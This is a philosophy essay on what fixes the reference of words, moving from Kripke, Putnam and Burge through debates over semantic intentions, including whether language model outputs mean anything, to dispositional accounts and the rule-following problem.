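# Whether dispositions and deference can fix reference without intentions

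## What it means for something to fix the reference of a word

A person who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still point at a tree and say "That is an elm". If the tree is a beech, the sentence is false. Yet nothing this speaker believes about elms distinguishes them from beeches. He might say that an elm is a common tree that loses its leaves in autumn, but that is just as true of a beech. Why, then, is his sentence about elms? This is a question about reference, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) defines as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to talk about.

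"Elm" is a kind term, which is a general term for a kind of thing, like "water", "gold" or "arthritis". The extension of a term is everything the term is true of, so the extension of "elm" is all elms. Hilary Putnam, who made the elm example famous in his essay *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), warned that this is an idealisation, since there are many borderline trees, and since "rabbit" has one extension when it means an animal and another when it means a coward. Terms with the same extension can also differ in meaning. If every creature with a heart has a kidney and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" have the same extension but different meanings.

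The study of which facts give words their reference is called metasemantics. In *Meta-Externalism vs Meta-Internalism in the Study of Reference*, Cohnitz and Haukioja say that a theory of reference should explain what makes words refer to the things they do. A fact fixes the reference of a word if it is all or part of what makes the word stand for what it stands for. Evidence about reference doesn't have to do this. For example, a reader can learn from a dictionary that "elm" stands for elms, but the dictionary isn't what makes it so.

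The puzzle about elms concerns semantic reference, which Saul Kripke distinguished from speaker's reference in *Speaker’s Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). Mary sees Smith in the distance, mistakes him for Jones, and says "Jones is raking leaves". The semantic reference of "Jones" is Jones, the man the name stands for, but Mary's speaker's reference on this occasion is Smith, the man she means to pick out. Soames, in *Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference*, describes her as saying something true about Smith and something false about Jones. Similarly, somebody who points at a beech and says "That elm needs water" may convey a truth about the beech, but this does not make "elm" apply to beeches.

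### The description theory and its troubles

On an old and natural view, a word refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs. Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* tries to refute a version of this view in which a speaker associates a cluster of properties with a name and believes that they pick out one individual. The name refers to whoever has most of those properties, with the more important ones counting for more. If nobody does, the name refers to nothing. The view also extends to kind terms, so "elm" applies to whatever fits the speaker's description of elms.

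Soames separates a strong form of the description theory, on which the description gives the meaning of the name, from a weak form, on which it only fixes the reference. Kripke's best-known argument is against the strong form. Aristotle might never have taught Alexander, but he could not have failed to be Aristotle, so "Aristotle" doesn't mean "the teacher of Alexander". This argument doesn't refute the weak form, which is the one that matters for what fixes reference. Kripke acknowledged that the weak form is appealing. If a speaker's beliefs fit two people equally well, it is hard to see at first what could make his words about one of them rather than the other.

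Kripke brought two further arguments against the description theory of names. One, the argument from ignorance, concerns speakers who know too little to single out the person they name. Most people who have heard of Cicero think of a famous Roman orator, and don't suppose that Rome had only one. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may be able to say only that he's "a physicist or something", which doesn't distinguish him from his colleague Murray Gell-Mann. Both speakers still refer to the right man. Richer descriptions are often circular, as when people identify Einstein as the discoverer of relativity theory, and relativity theory as Einstein's theory.

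The argument from error concerns speakers who associate a name with a description that actually fits someone else. Many people know only that the logician Kurt Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke asks his audience to suppose that an unknown man named Schmidt did the work, and that Gödel got hold of the manuscript and received the credit. The description theory implies that when these people say "Gödel proved incompleteness", they are saying something true about Schmidt, because he alone fits the description. Kripke thinks they are saying something false about Gödel. He also gives a historical example. Many people believe only that Giuseppe Peano discovered the Peano axioms for arithmetic. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, yet people who say "Peano" are not talking about Dedekind.

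A defender can try a more cautious description, such as "the man to whom people commonly attribute the proof". Kripke has two replies. First, if most people now correctly credit Dedekind with Peano's axioms, a speaker who still credits Peano would, on this proposal, be referring to Dedekind when he says "Peano". Second, and more seriously, the proposal is again circular. People attribute the proof to Gödel by saying "Gödel proved it", which attributes it to Gödel only if the name already refers to him. If everyone relied on everyone else's attributions, the name would never come to refer to anyone.

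Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich tested the verdict about Gödel and Schmidt in 2004 by putting versions of the story to ordinary speakers, whose judgements varied considerably, as Cohnitz and Haukioja recount. The question may have been a poor test, because asking people what a name refers to brings out their opinions about reference and not their use of names. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, notes that when Devitt and Porot tested use directly in 2018, the results largely favoured Kripke's side. Soames grants that a speaker discussing why "Gödel" took a certain step in the proof may well be talking about Schmidt. Kripke had already treated cases of this sort like that of Smith and Jones, holding that the speaker has in mind whoever wrote the proof but the name still stands for Gödel.

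The arguments are consistent with part of the theory. Kripke accepted that a description can fix a name's reference when someone uses it to introduce the name, as the London police did when they introduced "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. But if the verdicts are right, ordinary speakers don't need such a description, and they don't always refer to the thing that best fits their beliefs.

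### Naming and the chain

Kripke offered what he called a better picture of reference, and he was careful not to call it a theory. Someone introduces a name in an initial "baptism", by pointing at the thing or by describing it. For example, parents name a baby and talk about him to friends, and the name spreads from person to person in a chain. Kripke adds that the hearer at each link must intend to keep the reference. A speaker who has forgotten who told him about Feynman still refers to Feynman, because a chain of communication leads back to Feynman.

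On Kripke's picture, what a speaker refers to with a name depends on the actual chain of communication through which he got it, not on his beliefs about that chain. Suppose a speaker got "Cicero" from people who were talking about the orator, but mistakenly thinks he got it from Jones, who uses the name for a German spy. On this picture, he refers to the orator. If his reference depended on the description "the man Jones calls 'Cicero'", he would refer to the spy.

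David Lewis, whom Soames quotes, suggested a way to bring descriptions back in. The speaker's description might mention the chain itself, as in "the place I have heard of under the name 'Toromeo'". Such a description would often pick out the right thing. Soames objects that for the description to fix the reference, the speaker would also have to refer to the place because it fits the description, and he denies that she does. The natural alternative is that the place fits the description because she already refers to it.

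Kripke's account has gaps, some of which he pointed out himself. A causal chain runs from the name "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, but children who use the name probably aren't talking about him. In Soames's version of "Madagascar", a well-known case from the later literature, newcomers took the name from local people, who used it for part of the African mainland, and wrongly applied it to the island. The newcomers meant to keep the old reference, but the name came to refer to the island. So a causal chain from a name back to a thing isn't sufficient for the name to refer to it, and Kripke never claimed to have a complete list of the other conditions.

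### Water, elms and gold

Putnam made a parallel case for kind terms. He challenged the assumptions that knowing the meaning of a term is a matter of being in a certain psychological state and that the meaning determines the extension. Together they imply that two people in the same psychological state must use a term with the same extension. By "psychological state" he meant a state that doesn't presuppose the existence of anything besides the person in it.

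Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and seas is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. The two liquids look and taste the same and quench thirst equally well, and people on both planets call theirs "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have been exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings. Putnam holds that Oscar's word "water" still referred to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, although their scientists would have needed about fifty years to discover the difference.

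A speaker is supposed to fix the reference of "water" by pointing at a glass and saying "This is water". Other stuff then counts as water if it is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass. The definition lapses if the glass holds something other than what speakers around him have mostly been calling "water", such as gin. Scientists have to find out what makes something the same liquid, and any particular test for it could prove mistaken.

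If Putnam's judgement about Twin Earth is right, what is in a speaker's head does not by itself settle the extension of "water". No expert on either planet could have told the liquids apart in 1750, so the case doesn't depend on experts. It leaves open why hidden composition should matter. In a passage Martí quotes, Putnam allowed that our samples of water might have turned out to share nothing important except their superficial characteristics, in which case having enough of those would have sufficed for being water. Something therefore has to make "water" follow hidden structure where there is one. Cohnitz and Haukioja describe a view on which speakers' own dispositions do this, while the surroundings settle which substance the word picks out. A speaker's dispositions here are facts about what they would apply a term to in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise.

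Elms are a different sort of case, because many people can recognise them. Putnam says his concept of an elm is exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet when he says "elm" he refers to elms, and when he says "beech" he refers to beeches. He imagines a Twin Earth where people have the two words switched, to rule out the reply that some difference in his head must be responsible. His duplicate there is in the same state as he is, but uses "elm" to refer to beeches.

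Putnam explains the difference by the division of linguistic labour. People who wear wedding rings, people who sell them and people who test metals all need the word "gold", but only the testers need a reliable way of recognising the metal. The others can consult them when in doubt. The community therefore has a way of telling what belongs to the word's extension, even though not every member does. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which takes several people to operate, rather than to a hammer. He conjectured that every linguistic community has at least some terms that depend on this division of labour, though not all terms do. "Chair" doesn't, and "water" began to only with the rise of chemistry.

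This seems right as a description of how people get by, but it is much less clear what the arrangement consists in. Putnam speaks of "structured cooperation" between ordinary speakers and those who know the criteria. This could mean that the ordinary speaker intends to follow the experts, would consult them if it mattered, or simply speaks their language, which may or may not require deference. The division of labour also doesn't explain what gives the word its reference when the experts use it. Martí notes that Kripke and Putnam disagreed about the role of experts.

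### From words to thoughts

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that Putnam's conclusions about what words stand for also hold for what people think. He describes a patient with many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles, and that it is better than having liver cancer. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

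Burge then imagines a counterfactual situation in which the patient is the same but his community uses the word differently. The man has the same bodily history, pains and behavioral dispositions, and he hears and utters the same words at the same times. But doctors, dictionaries and informed laymen there use "arthritis" for a wider range of rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. Burge concludes that this man has no beliefs about arthritis, since the word doesn't mean arthritis in his community and it's hard to see how else he could have picked up the notion. The reviewer of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls his thought a "tharthritis"-thought. The actual patient has a false belief about arthritis, while his counterpart has a different belief, which may well be true given what his community means by the word.

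If Burge is right, two people can think about different things even though their bodies, experiences and dispositions, described without mention of meaning, are exactly alike. Anyone who holds that a speaker's dispositions fix reference has to deal with this case. The difference can't come from the doctor's correction either, since Burge remarks that the patient might have dropped dead as he first voiced his fear.

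The weak point in Burge's argument is his description of the actual patient. One could say instead that the patient has a private notion covering both joints and thigh, and is mistaken only about the word. His reaction counts in Burge's favour, because he drops the belief when he could have told the doctor that they were using the word differently. But the case doesn't settle what ties him to his community's usage.

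### Two questions

These cases raise two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what gives a public word its reference when someone uses it. The other is what gives a thinker's concept its reference. A concept here is a component of thought, which a word may express but which a thinker can have without a word for it. Putnam's cases bear on the first question. When he calls his elm concept and his beech concept the same, he uses "concept" to mean something in the head that is not enough to fix an extension. On Burge's approach, thoughts about elms and thoughts about beeches could differ in content even if nothing in the thinker's head distinguished them.

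A person can use a word for something without thinking about that thing, or think about it without having a word for it. A child who recites a line about elms in a school play utters the English word for elms, but may have no thoughts about elms. Someone who keeps noticing the same unfamiliar weed in her garden can think about that kind of plant for years without a word for it.

The same gap arises with AI systems that produce text. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, then usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It produces its output one piece at a time, computing each piece from its weights and the text so far. If the model prints "That is an elm", the word "elm" might stand for elms simply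 because it is an English word, whether or not anything inside the model stands for them.

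## What intentions are said to do in fixing reference

If "elm" can stand for elms simply because it is an English word, then perhaps nobody has to intend it to. An intention is a state of aiming to do something, such as talking about elms. In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, Devitt (2020) argues against the popular view that intentions to refer determine reference. He quotes Gómez-Torrente, who says that the vast majority of theorists now give intentions a key role in the reference of demonstratives (words like "this" and "that").

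Philosophers have given intentions at least four roles in fixing reference. Someone who introduces a word may intend it to stand for a certain thing, and someone who learns the word may intend to keep that reference. A speaker whose word has several meanings may intend one of them, and a speaker who knows several languages may intend to speak one rather than another. Even if one of these roles requires an intention, the others may not. In *Reference and Intentions to Refer*, Swain (1985) concludes that a speaker's intentions play some part in determining what an ambiguous expression refers to on an occasion, but do not settle how it came to have its possible referents in the language.

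### Introducing a word and keeping its reference

Explicit intentions, those their holder could state, are easiest to find when someone introduces a word. In one of Kripke's examples, Leverrier names Neptune before anyone has seen it, intending the name for whatever planet is disturbing the orbits of certain other planets. Somebody could also point at a tree and intend a new word to refer to trees of that kind.

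Kripke requires a speaker who learns a name from others to intend to keep the reference it already has. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and chooses it as a name for his pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. A causal chain still connects his use of the name to the Emperor, as it does for anyone who learns the aardvark's name from him, but Kripke denies that these chains are of the type required for referring to the Emperor.

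The aardvark example shows that hearing a word and repeating its sound isn't enough to keep its reference. It is weaker evidence that a speaker must intend to keep the reference, because the aardvark's owner intends to use the name for something new. The example fits equally well with the view that learners keep the reference unless they intend to change it. Swain takes a similar view of established names. She holds that their reference depends on causal chains, and that intentions matter only for breaking a chain and introducing a new referent. Other philosophers have offered direct counterexamples to Kripke's condition.

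Kripke also leaves unclear when the intention must be present. Bianchi (2012), in *Two Ways of Being a (Direct) Referentialist*, reads the passage as requiring an intention behind every later use, so that each speaker's mind determines the referent anew. Devitt suggested to him that Kripke may have meant only the moment of learning. Kripke's phrase "when he learns it" supports Devitt's reading, on which a woman who learned "elm" fifty years ago doesn't need to have anything in mind today about what it stands for.

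But how a speaker learned a name doesn't settle what he refers to when he later utters it. Suppose the aardvark's owner learned "Napoleon" properly at school and named his pet years later. He met Kripke's condition when he learned the name, yet when he calls "Napoleon!" to his pet, he is not calling the Emperor. He now has two names that sound alike, and something must determine which one he is using. Bianchi discusses the suggestion that only an intention could do this, and replies that even then, choosing which name to use would be different from determining what the name refers to. He adds that an utterance belongs to a particular name because it repeats earlier utterances of that name, and that repeating may not require an intention.

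Pepp (2016), in *What Determines the Reference of Names?*, doubts that repeating a name is enough to fix its reference. She imagines someone who talks by playing clips of other people's speech. This speaker takes a clip of someone talking about the bicycle company Bianchi and plays it to say something about the philosopher Bianchi. Pepp judges that the speaker refers to the philosopher. She concludes that a name refers to a thing on an occasion because the speaker's thinking of that thing produced the utterance. Her judgment about this case seems right, and it is hard to explain by the history of the sound alone. But the case involves a name with two well-known bearers, and a name with only one may not need the speaker's thought to fix its reference.

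### Ambiguous and context-sensitive words

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that no use of any expression has a literal meaning without the right intentions. This is the first premise of their larger argument, and the second is that language models lack such intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from ambiguity. Sita sees something in a window, believes that it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". But it is a piece of sports equipment, as everyone else can see, so her listeners naturally take her to mean that kind of bat. On that reading her sentence would be true, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that most people will judge it false. If so, her intention has helped to determine what "bat" means here, even though everything in the surroundings favours the other meaning. They add that if Sita couldn't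 tell which sort of bat it was, it would be odd for her to assert the sentence.

Pronouns raise the same issue. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. The word "tall" raises it too. Malik is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, and the average height for his age is between 102 and 109 centimetres. "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other five-year-olds but false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the speaker's intention determines the interpretation in such cases.

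This last claim is called intentionalism, and Viebahn, in *Ways of Using Words*, defends it for demonstratives, adjectives like "tall" and several other sorts of word. It is controversial. Pavese and Radulescu, in *Intentionalism out of control*, offer cases in which a speaker succeeds in referring but either lacks the intention to refer or doesn't know how to. Jesse Rappaport, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy (2017), makes the related observation that before anyone knew weight was relative to anything, people could say "The book weighs five pounds" and mean that it weighed five pounds on Earth, though they can hardly have had an explicit intention to add "on Earth". The "bat" case is better evidence for intentions than "tall" is, because Sita could easily say which meaning she had in mind.

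### From ambiguous words to all words

These examples all concern expressions that already have several interpretations open to them in English. "Elm" isn't obviously like that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye see the gap and give a further argument to close it:

1. Taken by themselves, expressions are only sounds, marks or gestures. People could interpret any set of them in infinitely many ways.
2. Conventions give expressions their standing meanings in a public language, and conventions are arbitrary. They also change, as the meaning of "awful" did.
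3. A language lets people communicate only if they reliably arrive at the same interpretation of what someone utters.
4. The speaker's communicative intention is necessary to determine which conventions govern an expression on a given occasion.

Their example for step 4 is "There is something in the boot". In Canadian English, "boot" stands for footwear, and in British English it may stand for the storage space at the back of a car. They say Sita's intention is necessary to determine which variety she is speaking.

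The argument depends almost entirely on step 4, and the example supports that step only for speakers who know both varieties of English. If Sita knows both, something has to settle which one she is speaking. But a Canadian who has never heard of a car's "boot" has nothing to choose between. His word could have meant something else if English had developed differently, but it doesn't follow that something in his mind has to rule out every language people might have spoken. Driving on the left is also an arbitrary convention, and some countries drive on the right. A driver in London is subject to the British rule because he is in Britain, not because he has that rule in mind instead of the French one.

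Place alone doesn't settle which language someone is speaking, so the comparison is imperfect. A Londoner who has just landed in Toronto, and doesn't know how Canadians use "boot", presumably still uses it to mean a car's storage space. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain this by saying that she intends to refer to the storage space and has reason to expect people to understand her. They hold that she could not mean this if she knew the Canadian use, because she would know that her audience had no way of recognising her intention. But the case can be explained just as well by her having learned the word in London, where people use it for part of a car. Only a speaker who had learned both uses would let us tell which explanation is right, and nobody has learned two uses of an unambiguous word.

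Steps 1 to 3 could also be true without step 4. Perhaps no sound would mean anything if people had never intended anything by sounds and settled into conventions. Intentions would then be necessary somewhere in the history of the language, but not behind each use of it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, because it preserves what the book's writer meant. In another of their examples, Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window, can't tell which kind of bat he meant, and later reports "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window". What she reports depends on his intention, not hers. They think this is rare with ambiguous words. It may be quite common with kind terms, since the man who can't tell an elm from a beech is always in much the same position.

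Slips of the tongue are a harder test. Suppose Sita is looking at a tree she knows is a beech and says "That's an elm" by mistake. The thought that led her to speak was about beeches, and she intended to tell people that the tree was a beech. Yet she literally said that it is an elm, which is why she corrects herself, and none of her intentions picked out elms. A defender of step 4 can reply that Sita still intended to speak English, and that the conventions of English make "elm" refer to elms. This may be right, but the remaining intention isn't about elms, and if it is present whenever an English speaker speaks English, it is hard to see what it adds to her having learned the language.

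### Explicit and implicit intentions

Even an intention to follow the conventions of English seems too demanding for a small child. Accounts of communicative intention based on the philosopher Paul Grice's work often require more. In one that Stephen Schiffer restates in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, a speaker means something by an utterance roughly when she has two intentions. The first is that she and her audience mutually know that the utterance has a certain feature, such as its meaning in their language. The second is that, on this basis, they mutually know that she wants the audience to have a certain belief consciously in mind. Four-year-olds don't seem to have these intentions when they ask for juice.

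Hattiangadi and Schoubye sympathise with the objection that such accounts over-intellectualise speech. They agree that speakers don't perform a mental ceremony with every word, that most people could not state the conventions they follow, and that a child can use words competently without any concept of a convention. But they think this is a problem only if the intentions have to be explicit, with content made up of concepts the speaker could put into words, and the intentions they have in mind are implicit.

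In their account, an implicit intention is a connection between something in the speaker that represents the world and what she says or does. Sita understands both meanings of "bat", so she has two concepts, one of the mammal and one of the equipment. If she believes that a bat is stuck in the window, her belief contains one of these concepts. If that belief leads her to speak, she implicitly intends to communicate what she believes, and her word "bat" refers to whatever the concept in her belief refers to. She does not need to think about words or about communicating.

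Hattiangadi and Schoubye treat Kripke's condition in the same way. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads about him on an unreliable web page. They say that she defers to the page's author without any explicit belief about that person. Her deference consists in having acquired, by reading the page, a concept of Peano that she can combine with others in thought and is disposed to express with his name. If she later called her aardvark "Peano", she would have to acquire a second concept, which would explain her uses of the name for the animal.

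This reply makes the first premise much more plausible, but it also brings implicit intentions close to dispositions. Two people, Ana and Ben, could be disposed to call exactly the same trees "elm", Ana because she thinks they are elms and Ben because a hypnotist has trained him to make the sound when he sees certain leaves. Only Ana has an implicit intention, because Ben lacks a thought that is already about elms and that explains what he says. So an implicit intention differs from a bare disposition in what its cause represents.

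It is less clear whether this amounts to an intention, because a thought can explain an utterance without being what the speaker wants to communicate. Ana may whisper "Good night" to her aunt because she believes that her uncle is asleep, but she isn't telling her aunt that he is asleep. The thought therefore has to explain the words in the right way. One could say that Ana must speak in order to express the thought, but this relies on the ordinary notion of an intention, which still needs an account. Or one could say that she must have a stable link between the concept and the word, so that thoughts containing the concept tend to cause her to use the word. That is a disposition with a certain cause, and someone who thinks that dispositions fix the reference of words could accept it.

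There may be another way to distinguish intentions from other states that guide speech. The philosopher Stephen Neale has suggested that speakers have "tacit" intentions about certain unpronounced parts of a sentence. Daniel Harris objects, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, that only a self-contained component of the mind represents these parts, so people can't have intentions about them. If he is right, guiding speech isn't enough to make a state an intention. A natural further requirement is that the state should respond to what else the speaker believes and wants. A woman's decision to call an elm a beech as a joke meets this requirement. It isn't obvious that the link between "elm" and her concept of elms meets it when she uses the word in the ordinary way.

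### What "without intentions" can mean

The claim that reference needs no intentions can be weak or strong. The weakest version is only that speakers need no explicit intentions about what their words stand for, which few people in this debate would deny. Mandelkern and Linzen, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye criticise, say that any intention a speaker needs must be a lightweight intention to take part in a linguistic community, and that many speakers could not articulate this intention if asked.

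A stronger claim is that reference doesn't need implicit intentions either. On this view, a speaker's word "elm" could refer to elms even if no thought about elms explains why he says it. His dispositions and his reliance on other people could still matter, as long as neither has to contain a thought that is already about elms.

A stronger claim is that no mental state of the speaker helps fix the reference of his words. Bianchi calls this the social model of language and contrasts it with the psychological model, on which an expression refers to something because the speaker is thinking of it. On the social model, a speaker's beliefs and desires explain why he said "elm" and not "beech", but not why "elm" refers to elms. McKinsey combines the two models for names, holding that a use of a name refers to someone only if it belongs to a practice of using that name for him and the speaker has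 him in mind.

Dispositions and deference matter most to the claim about implicit intentions. The weakest claim is true whether or not dispositions and deference fix reference. The social model would exclude a speaker's dispositions, as well as his intentions, from fixing reference, at least if a disposition to apply a word is a fact about his mind.

### The regress

There is a general argument that intentions can't be the ultimate source of reference. An intention to use "elm" for elms is an intention about elms, so anyone who has it already has a concept of elms. If that concept gets its reference from a further intention to use it for elms, then that intention must also contain a concept of elms. Either it is the same concept, and the explanation is circular, or it is a different one, and its reference also needs explaining. So if anyone has a concept of elms, some such concept must get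 its reference from something other than an intention about elms.

Kripke acknowledged part of this when he remarked that his account of how names spread takes the notion of intending to use the same reference "as a given". He also pointed out that a man who resolves to use "Cicero" for the man he calls "Cicero" has determined no reference. In *Indeterminacy and reference*, Raatikainen raises a similar difficulty for philosophers who think that speakers fix reference with descriptions in the mind. The parts of those descriptions must also refer to things, and it isn't plausible that we are directly acquainted with all those things.

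The argument allows that once Sita has a concept of the mammal, an intention can settle that she is using "bat" for it. The regress concerns how the concept got its reference, and implicit intentions can't explain that any better than explicit ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that implicit attitudes encode information without concepts, but Sita's implicit intention to talk about the mammal exists only because a thought containing her concept of the mammal explains her words. They also say that internal representations in general correspond to things in the world and vary systematically with them. If the concept gets its reference from that sort of correspondence, it doesn't get it from an intention.

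Grice's followers can accept the conclusion. Schiffer, in the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, describes their programme as reducing questions about what language is about to questions about what thought is about. The programme was never meant to explain how thoughts come to be about things, but it can't presuppose the reference of words. Kripke defined the speaker's referent as the thing that the speaker wants to talk about and believes to be the semantic referent, which presupposes semantic reference. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, argues for this sort of reason that Kripke's definition is incompatible with the programme.

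Pepp also explains reference in terms of thought, and leaves open what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. One of her examples suggests that an intention need not be what does this. A woman hears the name "Cicero" for the first time, means to ask about him, and then forgets both the name and the conversation. Later she remembers that there was something she meant to ask about, and says "That is something I wanted to ask about". Pepp holds that the woman is referring to Cicero, because she is thinking of him, although she has no name for him and no description that would single him out. Her thought seems to be about Cicero just because somebody mentioned him to her.

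A more ambitious reply is that the learner's intention needn't contain the concept it helps to create. Someone who hears the word "elm" for the first time can intend to use it for whatever the speaker was using it for. He needs a concept of that speaker and of using a word for something, but not of elms. This seems correct, and it may be how people acquire many of their concepts. Swain allows intentions a similar role in setting the standard of correct use for kind terms. An intention to apply "gold" to all and only shiny, yellow, metallic things may guide people, but she denies that it sets the standard. If any intention does, it is the more general intention to refer to the things that actually belong to the kind.

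But this only moves the problem, because the learner's intention also contains concepts whose reference must be fixed. The speaker he relies on got the word from someone else, and the chain ends with people who had nobody to borrow it from. Swain argues that attempts to build the reference of words out of individual intentions are either circular or credit people with implausible intellectual abilities before they had language. Raatikainen makes a similar point about descriptions, saying that our early ancestors did not have to master a theory of reference before they could name anything. Whoever first pointed at an elm could intend a word for "that kind of tree" only if he could already perceive trees and group some of them together.

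One could also say that thought gets its reference from language. Bianchi has some sympathy with an extreme version of the social model, on which we think of an individual because we think with an expression that refers to that individual. On this view, the man who can't recognise elms thinks about them by thinking with the word "elm", which avoids the regress for him. But the word still needs a reference, and if whoever introduced it had to intend it for elms, the same question arises about the introducer's concept of elms. Bianchi notes that the social model allows the mind a crucial role when someone introduces a name, but thinks it would be more consistent to give the mind no such role even then.

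Each of these replies leaves some concepts or words whose reference no intention can have fixed. If "elm" is one of them, whatever fixes its reference can't already be about elms in the way an intention is. An obvious candidate is a tendency to respond differently to elms than to other trees, since an animal could have it without any thought about elms. But sceptics about rules deny that any such tendency could settle what a word correctly applies to.

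## Dispositions to apply a term, and the problem of error

Most English speakers call horses "horse" and, most of the time, don't call anything else "horse". On the simplest dispositional account of reference, that is why the word refers to horses:

*Term T refers to kind K for speaker S if and only if, in conditions C, S is disposed to apply T to all and only Ks.*

In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian (1989) treats a formula much like this one, but without the conditions C, as the basic form of any theory on which a symbol stands for whatever regularly causes people to use it.

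The dispositional account needs no prior intention, so it avoids the regress that arises for intentions. A glass is disposed to break when dropped, and nothing in the glass is about breaking. Dispositions also cover cases that nobody has met yet. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, imagines people who have used the word "karatakai" for the colour of a certain ripe fruit and then come across a shade they have never seen. Their past uses don't settle whether the word applies to it. But they may already have been disposed to call it "karatakai", and it is natural to think that this disposition settles whether the word applies.

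To apply a word to something is to judge that it is one of the things the word stands for. But people also use words for other reasons, such as saying "horse" to answer a question about a film. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example, in which the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" can bring a symbol for dogs to mind. This is not a false belief about anything. A dispositional account therefore has to distinguish judgements from other uses without saying what the judgements are about. The rest of this section assumes that it can.

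### A cow on a dark night

Neil recognises horses easily in daylight. One dark night he sees a cow that looks rather like a horse and says "horse". He is disposed to say the same whenever the night is dark enough and the cow looks enough like a horse. If C includes all circumstances, the things he is disposed to call "horse" are horses and certain cows on dark nights. The formula then implies that his word refers to all of these, and that what he said about the cow was true.

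Philosophers call this the problem of error, and also the disjunction problem, because the formula makes "horse" refer to things that are horses *or* cows in the dark. The cow would drop out of the extension of "horse" at sunrise. Boghossian, who gave this example, points out that the formula gives the word the wrong extension and also makes mistakes impossible by definition, since anything Neil is disposed to call a horse would be one.

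Adding more speakers doesn't solve the problem of error. If the cow can fool Neil, Boghossian says, it can fool 17,000 people just like him, because bad light and good disguises affect similar creatures in similar ways. If correct use were whatever the community is disposed to say, all of them would be right.

The obvious remedy is to restrict C to exclude dark nights. But defining C as the conditions in which Neil calls only horses "horse" would be useless, because that assumes the word refers to horses. Boghossian therefore requires a dispositional theory to identify the dispositions that fix reference without mentioning what any word means or what any thought is about.

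### Plus and quus

The best-known attack on dispositional accounts comes from Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke presents the argument as Wittgenstein's, or at least as Wittgenstein's argument struck him, and doesn't endorse it, so philosophers attribute it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the main example. A woman who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" for a different function, quaddition. The quaddition of two numbers is their sum if both are smaller than 57, and otherwise it is 5. If he is right, she should have answered 5 to use "plus" as she always has. The suggestion is mad, as Kripke says, but all her past answers fit quaddition as well as they fit addition.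 The sceptic accepts her arithmetic and allows her to know every fact about her past behaviour and states of mind, then asks which of these facts made it true that she meant addition. If none did, then no fact makes it true that she means addition now.

She could reply that she was disposed all along to answer 125. But the problem of error arises here too. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. He has made a mistake in addition, but his dispositions perfectly fit a different function, addition without carrying.

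The sceptic can also challenge the claim that she intended to add. Perhaps she once told herself that to add two numbers one counts out a heap for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". She could have meant an operation that is just like counting unless one of the original heaps had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. He can ask the same about an intention to use "horse" for animals of a certain kind. That intention excludes cows in the dark only if her thought of that kind already excludes them.

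Colin McGinn objects that the sceptic's argument works for words but not for concepts. A person can use an old word with a new meaning by mistake, but using a concept with a new content would just be using a different concept. Boghossian replies that the argument doesn't depend on changes of meaning over time. A thought is true in some circumstances and false in others, and the sceptic can ask what determines which, whether or not the thought is in words. The answer can't always be a further thought. So if the sceptic's argument rules out dispositions as what fixes meaning, it also rules out past intentions.

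Boghossian himself responds by treating the contents of thoughts as basic facts, which no other facts explain. He argues that Kripke's sceptic never shows that such facts are impossible. Someone who accepts this can hold that intentions fix the reference of words, but must give up explaining why those intentions are about horses. In later work Boghossian argued that following a rule can't always depend on a belief or other attitude about what the rule requires. Broome (2012) agrees, and considers whether people might ultimately follow rules through what he calls a "blind disposition". He takes Boghossian to worry that such a disposition would be mere causation, but thinks it involves more than that.

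### Do dispositions run out?

Some numbers are so large that the woman would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition for all the numbers she could ever deal with and gives 5 for the rest, and her dispositions then fit both functions. The same argument seems to apply to "horse". Nobody could ever reach the horses on Alpha Centauri, if there are any, so perhaps nobody is disposed to call them anything. If so, dispositions don't explain why the word refers to all horses and not just to nearby ones.

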